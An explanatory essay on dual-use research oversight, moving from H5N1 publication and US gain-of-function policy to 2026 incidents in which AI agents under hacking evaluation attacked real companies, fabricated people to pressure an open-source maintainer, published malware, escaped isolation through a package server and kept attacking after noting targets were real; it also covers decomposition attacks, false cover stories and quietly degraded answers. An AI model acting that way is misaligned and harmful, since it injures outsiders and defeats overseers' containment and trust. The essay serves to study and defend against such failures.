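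The six dissenting votes show how little experts agreed even after reading the same evidence. Supporters of publication said that countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for, and that a capable laboratory could work out much of the method anyway. Opponents replied that publication could never be undone, while its benefit to surveillance was uncertain because few countries could sequence viruses fast enough to act on the information. The case for publishing was probably stronger once the details had circulated among reviewers and at conferences, which is a reason to review such work before it begins.

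FAR.AI now uses the same plan for its jailbreak results, sharing details only with vetted readers. Its task is easier because a developer can fix a jailbreak, which makes the withheld details much less useful. There is no equivalent fix for the human immune system, although a vaccine comes close.

### Reviewing research before it starts

A great deal of biology is dual-use research, meaning work that could do both good and harm. Governments therefore try to pick out a small part of it, "dual-use research of concern", whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The United States issued its first policy on such research in March 2012, while the advisory board was reconsidering the H5N1 papers.

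Under that policy, reviewers first asked whether a project used any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and then whether it could have any of seven effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or making a vaccine useless. If both answers were yes, they judged whether the results could be misused directly. They then weighed the benefits and could ask for a different experiment, tighter security or a plan for what to publish. A 2014 policy required universities to do their own reviews, and guidance in 2017 added a pre-funding review of work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

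A list of biological agents is easy to apply, but it misses dangerous work on any agent that isn't on it. In 2024 the US government combined its policies on this research into one and extended it to many more agents. Government guidance divided the research into two categories and required an additional department-level review for the second, which covers work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

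Unlike containment and the select agent rules, dual-use review considers what an experiment would create and what other people could do with the result, so excellent containment and trustworthy staff are not enough. It still has little to do with the scientist's motive. Fouchier and Kawaoka had good reasons for their work, but the board worried about what their readers might do with it. Under the treaty that bans biological weapons, by contrast, whether someone may hold a pathogen depends on their purpose.

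### US policy in late 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for some of the research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied until the replacement was ready. The deadline was in early September 2025, but the replacement did not arrive until 20 July 2026.

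The new policy replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight described in its three predecessors, but leaves the select agent regulations in force. The older policies supervised risky research, while this one bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by outcome. The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, better at resisting drugs or vaccines, or able to infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A project is banned if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and the result could seriously harm society. The H5N1 experiments would almost certainly have met this definition, since they aimed to make a dangerous virus spread through the air.

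Projects that only might produce a banned outcome go through several steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project could do so and signs a statement.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to write a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcome.
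4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides, and the committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The policy relies heavily on the first step, because the others follow only if the scientist sees a danger. Funding agencies must look for projects that scientists have wrongly cleared, and the national body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that report no danger. Scientists or institutions can lose federal funding for up to five years over a false statement.

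The policy was only partly in operation by early December 2026. It gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. Potentially dangerous projects remain suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported that the suspension affects 40 projects. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

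ASPR (2026), the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies, says in its summary that the policy replaces complex and subjective rules with a single clear standard. Many scientists disagree that it is clear. According to the report on Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict. The policy's text supports this criticism. It rules out some research "in any circumstance", but according to a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh the benefits for vaccines and drugs. The number of projects the ban stops will depend on how the agencies reconcile these two provisions.

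The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely. That is a good answer to the danger of an accident, but better facilities can't reduce the danger that someone will misuse the published results.

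The policy also suggests that journals "could consider" a stricter review for such papers but doesn't require one. Because it applies to federal funding, a private laboratory that takes no government money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, although the select agent rules still bind the laboratory if it holds a listed pathogen.

Research done entirely on a computer is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The exemption covers building and using AI models that design new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will only convene a group to monitor developments in this computer work. A scientist who proposes to make one of the designs in a laboratory must go through the review, and that is also when the ban can apply. If the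 design itself is dangerous, a user can therefore get it from an AI model before the policy applies.

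## Accidents during safety testing of AI agents

Biosafety rules exist because careful, well-meaning scientists can still release a pathogen. In the summer of 2026, organisations that test AI agents for hacking ability learned that their work carried a similar risk. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working for many steps without a person directing it. During the tests, agents attacked uninvolved companies and people without being told to.

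### AISI's test in July 2026

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare two of its simulated networks, or cyber ranges. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, as is usual in such tests. It also gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and onto the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

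Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These counts don't give reliable failure rates because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and public messages that later agents found and used.

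The agents' activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days because AISI had no monitor watching this test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI gives several possible causes. The task was hard, and the agents kept looking for other ways to finish it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the range contained no solution, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier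 models and didn't revisit that judgement soon enough. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI's longer technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor.

There had been some warning on 21 July, when AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. But deceiving a stranger is much more serious than cheating on a test, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe.

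### The Irregular, Meta and Hugging Face incidents

The agents in AISI's test used an outside connection that AISI had opened on purpose. In tests run by Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers, the connection was a mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

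In one of these tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. An OpenAI model attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target in a test by Irregular. In a different test, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into another company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

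Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had described, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Unnamed sources said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered the internal systems of the company it broke into.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company investigated with an open-weight model, was also a testing accident. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI (2026) published in August, the agents were supposed to have no outside access except through a server that fetched software for them to install. They found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet and exchange messages. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Unlike the agents in the other incidents, they got past a working barrier.

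| Incident | Safeguards | Internet access intended? | Who it affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber classifiers off | Yes | An open-source project, its maintainer and other GitHub users | AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |
| Irregular, OpenAI model | Reduced | No | The owner of one website | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Irregular, Claude models | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training still in place | No | Three organisations in the first three incidents, and others in a fourth | Anthropic searched old records |
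| Irregular, Meta model | Apparently reduced | No | One company | Meta disclosed it after Anthropic reported the same fault |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI models | Production classifiers off | Only to install software | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI itself | Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and an OpenAI alert three days later led to the cause |

Anthropic's cases show how easily such accidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching the records of 141,006 runs. If it had read a random 1 per cent of those records, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached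 by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks either.

### Why vetting the testers would not have helped

These testers would have passed any check on who they were and what they wanted the models for, so such a check would not have stopped their agents from attacking strangers. The developers already trusted AISI with unprotected models. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing models they had built themselves, and Irregular was working for them.

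In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which distinguishes control incidents from misuse. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's stated or implied limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. If a criminal has an agent upload malicious software, that is misuse. If the agent uploads the software because an attacker hid instructions in a web page it read, that is also not primarily a control incident. When Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to win a test, it was a control incident, although the effect on the 15 systems that ran the software would have been the same in all three cases.

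Accidents and misuse have different causes but share some controls. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. An evaluator who has such classifiers switched off therefore loses protection against both accidents and misuse. Isolation also protects against both, at least in hacking tests. An accident can also make misuse easier. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, where a criminal could also have found it.

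Vetting could still be useful if it examined how the tester would run the test. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta two days after the company's disclosure with concerns about how it isolates its tests, detects unusual behaviour and authorises reduced safeguards. For a well-meaning tester, questions about these practices are more useful than questions about motive. But AISI had good answers to most of them before July, and even a thorough review might have missed the one test in which AISI allowed open internet access.

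### Whether isolation, instructions or monitoring would have

Isolation would have prevented most of these attacks. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been offline, as everyone thought they were. AISI's agents couldn't have contacted the maintainer without an internet connection. The Hugging Face attack is the exception, because OpenAI had tried to isolate those agents and they found a way out.

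The evidence on clearer instructions is mixed. In July, Anthropic thought Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models, which had mistaken real systems for simulated ones because of a misleading prompt.

Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation after a closer study. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence edited. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The unreleased model that had stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it carried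 on in most of the reruns.

Newer models do somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet. The trend also differs between companies. In September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often in simulations than the company's earlier models.

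Training is probably part of the cause, and an outside tester can't change it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Before that training, the model did nothing as bad, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. A tester who receives a finished model doesn't know how many such tasks were in its training, so clear instructions are worth giving but shouldn't be the only barrier. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

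Live monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. But both companies tested their monitors on incidents they had already studied, which are easier to catch than new ones. One of the monitors Anthropic uses to check records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

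Hacking tests are also hard to monitor because the forbidden behaviour looks so much like the assigned task. A model that breaks into a server may be doing what the test requires, or it may be attacking a system outside the test range. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise, and to have it follow network traffic as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

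### Borrowing from biosafety

A biosafety level depends on the work as well as the pathogen. Evaluators could similarly grade a test by how capable the model is, which safeguards are off and what the agent can reach. An agent that can barely complete a beginner's hacking exercise may be safe enough to test with an internet connection. The same test with Mythos 5 belongs in a higher grade, and AISI's mistake was in effect to keep the old grade. Developers have started to set such thresholds. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Anthropic's new rules cover outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. But each company sets its own threshold, with no common scale like the four biosafety levels.

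Unlike a virus, an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment. The US agencies tell testers to design their security expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Anthropic asks its partners to check for weaknesses before the real test by having the model try to escape, offline and under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment.

Incident reporting carries over more easily, and the events of that summer are a good argument for it. One public report led to the discovery of a fault that had put strangers at risk since at least January. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and Meta made its announcement a week later.

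However, most of this reporting was voluntary. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. An American laboratory that releases a select agent must report the release. The US agencies' practices for AI include notifying the government and the people affected, but no one has to follow them.

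The agencies also want testers to record near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. OpenAI appears to have had one in late May, when an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and accessing the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related server failure on 5 July didn't know how significant that behavior was. They repaired the server and resumed the tests, and within about a week agents were inside Hugging Face. The seventh of the agencies' ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting.

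OpenAI has since adopted a stop condition. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. That is long enough for an agent to try thousands of things, and OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for serious cases. Anthropic's live classifier acts sooner. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

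Agents also need a way to stop when they can't solve a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages to one another. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution, and AISI is adding similar checks. These checks help with broken tasks, but a test of the most capable models still needs some tasks that no model has solved, to show whether a new model is better. For those tasks, it seems safer to let the agent report that it's stuck and to count that as an acceptable result. OpenAI is training its models to stop in this way.

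### What isolation costs

The main objection to isolating every test is that a real attacker can look up a manual, download a tool or rent a server in the middle of an attack. If an isolated agent fails, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only these resources, and may report that a dangerous model is safe. AISI opened the connection for this reason, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh such realism against the risk.

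In response to the objection, AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It has also added network controls meant to keep tests as realistic as is safe, which it already used in all its other evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had made these changes, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. Anthropic also makes offline testing the default. It considers exceptions for unreleased models if it can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model goes out of bounds.

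A common compromise is to let agents reach a short list of approved sites through a monitored gateway, as the US agencies suggest. This keeps some realism, although the evaluator has to guess what an attacker would need. But OpenAI's software server was a similar limited connection, and agents used it to reach the whole internet. It would be safer to copy the tools into the test environment first and then cut the connection. OpenAI has moved in this direction, and in October it described offline environments for training and testing in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

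Offline testing seems the better default, because an evaluator can adjust for a score that is somewhat too low but can't undo an attack on a stranger. The evaluator could estimate the shortfall by giving a weaker model the same tasks with and without an internet connection, under close supervision. Offline testing wouldn't work for every evaluation, though. It can't measure whether an agent can research a target online, for example, unless someone builds a convincing copy of the relevant sites.

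These incidents have so far led only to advisory standards. The US practices are voluntary. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that a tester can quickly revoke. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help developers work out practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't trying to impose requirements. OpenAI said in August that Irregular, whose faulty test environment had affected three developers, was writing a white paper on how to contain such tests. Irregular had apparently not published it by early December.

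## Inferring purpose from activity

Isolating a test protects people outside it from a runaway agent, whatever the tester intends. To prevent misuse, a developer also has to estimate what each user wants the model for, often from little more than what the user types. The more differently legitimate and malicious users behave, the more this text reveals about their purpose.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, makes this precise. It works with odds, so if one user in 1,000 is malicious, the odds of malice are 1 to 999. When the developer sees a user do something, the rule updates those odds:

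odds of malice afterwards = odds of malice beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for an activity is the share of malicious users who do it divided by the share of legitimate users who do it. If a third of each group asks for a working exploit, the ratio is 1, so such a request doesn't change the odds that a user is malicious. When both groups behave alike, monitoring them for longer doesn't help a developer tell them apart.

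### A filter and an identity check

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them are malicious. A content filter, which checks only the applicants' requests, flags 95 per cent of the malicious applicants. It also flags 60 per cent of the legitimate ones, because their work involves the same subjects. An identity check passes 10 per cent of the malicious applicants and 98 per cent of the legitimate ones.

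| Result | Malicious people | Legitimate people | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags them | 95 | 59,940 | 0.16% |
| Filter doesn't flag them | 5 | 39,960 | 0.013% |
| Identity check passes them | 10 | 97,902 | 0.010% |
| Identity check rejects them | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

The filter flags nearly all the malicious applicants, but a flag is only weak evidence of malice. Its likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises the chance that an applicant is malicious from 0.10 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The identity check admits 10 malicious users among about 97,900. A developer that refused everyone the filter flagged would have a similar proportion of malicious users among those it admitted, but it would turn away 30 times as many legitimate applicants as the identity check does.

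About 96 per cent of the people the identity check rejects are legitimate, so failing it is a reason to ask for more evidence but a poor basis for an accusation.

### How much risk is worth taking

Whether 10 bad users are too many depends on how much harm they could do. Let B be the benefit from admitting a legitimate user and H the harm from admitting a malicious one. If the chance that a user is malicious is p, admitting them is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. This is positive when p is below the break-even point, B/(B + H).

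Suppose each legitimate user produces $1,000 of benefit and each malicious user does $5 million of damage, perhaps by breaking into companies. Admitting users is then worthwhile only if the chance that a user is malicious is below about 0.02 per cent. Without the identity check, that chance is 0.1 per cent, so the developer should admit nobody. With the check, it falls to 0.01 per cent, and admission is worthwhile because it produces $98 million of benefit and $50 million of harm.

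If each malicious user instead does $10 billion of damage, for example by starting an epidemic, the break-even chance drops to one in 10 million, and the people who passed the check are about 1,000 times too likely to be malicious. To break even, the check would have to let through only one malicious applicant in 10,000, instead of one in ten. It's hard to see how any document check could do that.

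H is an average, so it must account for attempts that fail. If a malicious user has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the $10 billion disaster, H is $10 million, and the same check almost breaks even. H should also exclude any harm the person could have done with a model anyone can download. Nobody knows these quantities well, especially for biological weapons, so the formula is more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for making the decision.

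Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the system then handed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, with most of the improvement in everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research. A better classifier can tell a question about lab results from one about virology, but this doesn't help when a vaccine developer and a weapon maker both ask about virology.

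### What a request leaves out

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that no amount of work on analysing requests will settle such cases. For example, a vaccine designer needs to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might need to know this too. Blocking the question denies the vaccine designer an answer. If the developer allows it, the other person can use a decomposition attack, which splits an obviously harmful request into parts that each look ordinary. Making the model harder to jailbreak doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can ask each part without a jailbreak.

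*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, makes the same point about phishing. A phishing email can be a normal message about a deadline with a link in it. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

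A model could try to infer the context from the conversation, but Wybitul points out that the user supplies all of it and can make it up. The proposed remedy is to combine a classifier with facts that are harder to fake, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate. In terms of Bayes' rule, these facts add a signal with a likelihood ratio far from 1 when the content's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

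Wybitul estimates that even a crude version of the system, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. That average covers all users, and a virologist would face the check constantly. But a virologist whose questions the model already refuses would lose nothing by being offered a way to get answers. The argument is weaker for questions the model currently answers, because the check would restrict access for people who have done nothing wrong. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful projects may break down entirely into pieces of knowledge that harmless work also needs. The paper proposes the system but reports no trial of it.

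### False claims of purpose

Users can also state their purpose, but attackers may lie about it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

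The cover stories in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are more varied. One presented a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia as a defensive tool against disinformation. A Moscow procurement manager, who was probably buying for Russian government and defence customers, claimed that some German-made magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of paid bug reports would have made a criminal look like an honest researcher.

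Other attackers needed no story because they used someone else's account. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's traffic blended in with the owners' traffic, and an identity check on a key's owner reveals nothing about the thief. Evaluators are attractive targets for key theft because they may have access that nobody else has. A Russian-speaking group broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system, took its keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, but never got one.

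In biology, users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Even an honest answer from one of them would have misled a developer. Anthropic's own cases are also ambiguous. One customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a grant application about the genes that poxviruses use to evade the immune system. The applicant planned to delete such a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus, but knowing which gene matters is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen its effect. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists in these cases meant harm. It concludes that it can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that a classifier alone therefore can't allow the benefits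 while preventing the harm.

Since anyone can claim a good purpose, a developer might train its models to ignore such claims or even distrust them. A small experiment suggests that some models did distrust them. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a harmless task in which a model had to rewrite a dangerous question and its context as a safe one of the same length and technical level. The experimenter ran 100 such items three times on four models, with and without the phrase "for AI safety research". The phrase increased refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

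This was a quick test of one phrase on one task, and all four models are now old. The phrase may also have drawn attention to the dangerous question rather than aroused suspicion about the user. Still, suspicion would have some logic. Suppose 20 per cent of malicious users say that they do safety research, compared with 2 per cent of legitimate users. The claim is then evidence of malice, with a likelihood ratio of 10. But if only one user in 1,000 is malicious, 99 per cent of the people who make the claim are still telling the truth, and refusing them mostly penalises researchers for being open.

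### Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to infer purpose from building and training models, which many AI safety researchers also do. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document that came with Fable 5. It said the model would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning.

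For cyber and biology requests, Fable 5 visibly switched the user to a weaker model. Here, Fable 5 itself would give a worse answer, with no sign that it had done so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Anthropic's reasons for the limits themselves were that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that it wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, adds that the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States and its allies in AI chips and the software that runs on them.

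Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that the restriction was backwards, and that if Anthropic wanted to slow down self-improving AI, it should stop using its best model for frontier development and let everyone else use it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such work but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

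The secrecy is the bigger problem for research. An evaluator can count refusals and report that they lowered the score, but if the safeguards quietly make the answers worse, the evaluator will underestimate the model's ability. Someone using the model to debug a safety experiment could spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the release. Flagged requests now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and software that calls the model directly gets a reason for the refusal. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

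Visible refusals involve a trade-off. An attacker who sees a refusal learns that the request crossed the line and can reword it until it gets through. The reworded request looks like a legitimate one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. To prevent this, the developer has to refuse a wider range of requests, which blocks more harmless work. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives after the change.

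But hiding a safeguard helps less than it appears to, because people who don't know it has affected them can't complain. The developer loses its best source of information about false positives, and outsiders can't check its claim that there are few. A researcher who sees a refusal can appeal, switch to another model or apply for wider access. A visible safeguard therefore seems better for research, even if it blocks more requests.

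### Signals that differ

A single request is rarely enough to tell a researcher from an attacker, but a longer record of activity sometimes is. Anthropic says it eventually detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attack was sustained. The group's tools would not have exposed it, since they were mostly open-source programs that professional testers use.

The targets of an attack can help show its purpose, because an attacker needs a real network, while someone studying a model's abilities can use a practice one. Professional testers also attack real systems, but they have the owners' consent, so a developer can ask who the client is. It would be unusual for a tester's clients to include thirty organisations across several industries and countries. Yet a real target doesn't prove malice. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real companies during tests that everyone involved believed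 were safe.

The scale of someone's requests is limited evidence of their purpose, because safety researchers also automate their work. The espionage group sent several requests per second, faster than any person could type, but participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty seem to have used automation too. In a best-of-N attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A researcher measuring how well that attack works sends the same prompts.

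A developer can probably learn the most about users' purpose from what they do with a result. After breaking in, the espionage group had Claude extract passwords, create a hidden account for later use and sort the stolen data by its intelligence value. A tester with permission might copy a few records to prove that the break-in worked, but would have no reason to rank them by intelligence value. Anthropic describes an even clearer case, involving Chinese-speaking operators who were probably in Hunan province. In one set of sessions they looked for unknown flaws in security products and tested them in their own laboratory. Those sessions on their own could easily have passed for honest security research, but in another set the operators tried to exploit the same kinds of products at government organisations around the world.

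Weak signals can also add up. Ten signals that are each twice as common among malicious users as among other users, and that occur independently within each group, multiply the odds that a user is malicious by 2^10, or 1,024. That turns odds of 1 to 999 into roughly even odds. But real signals overlap. A hundred similar requests for exploits are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred, and a developer can combine signals from different accounts only if it knows that the accounts belong to the same person.

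Narayanan's essay argues that inferring purpose from an account's activity is much easier than judging requests one at a time. Analysts can look at hundreds of queries from one account and can treat any attack that takes place as evidence of intent. But this evidence comes late. A ban stopped the espionage group only after some of its intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

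Late detection may be enough for moderate harms, because the developer can warn the victims and close the account before the next attack. In the break-even formula, it reduces H. It does little about a single catastrophic act, because the first attack causes the disaster.

### What logging costs

Connecting requests over days or weeks requires storing them. Anthropic began to require this for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, even for organisations whose contracts had promised that it would keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the period at 30 days. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

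These protections weren't enough for banks, healthcare providers and law firms, which couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data in this way would violate their privacy obligations, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. But keeping no records has also helped people conceal their activity. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't available used a no-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

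As a compromise, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitoring looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. It alerts the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until it was ready.

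This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief using a bank's stolen key, since the bank wants to catch both. It would fail if the customer itself were misusing the model, because the alert would go to the people responsible. The arrangement therefore depends on establishing beforehand that the customer is trustworthy, which is easier with a large bank than with a three-person security firm or an independent safety researcher.

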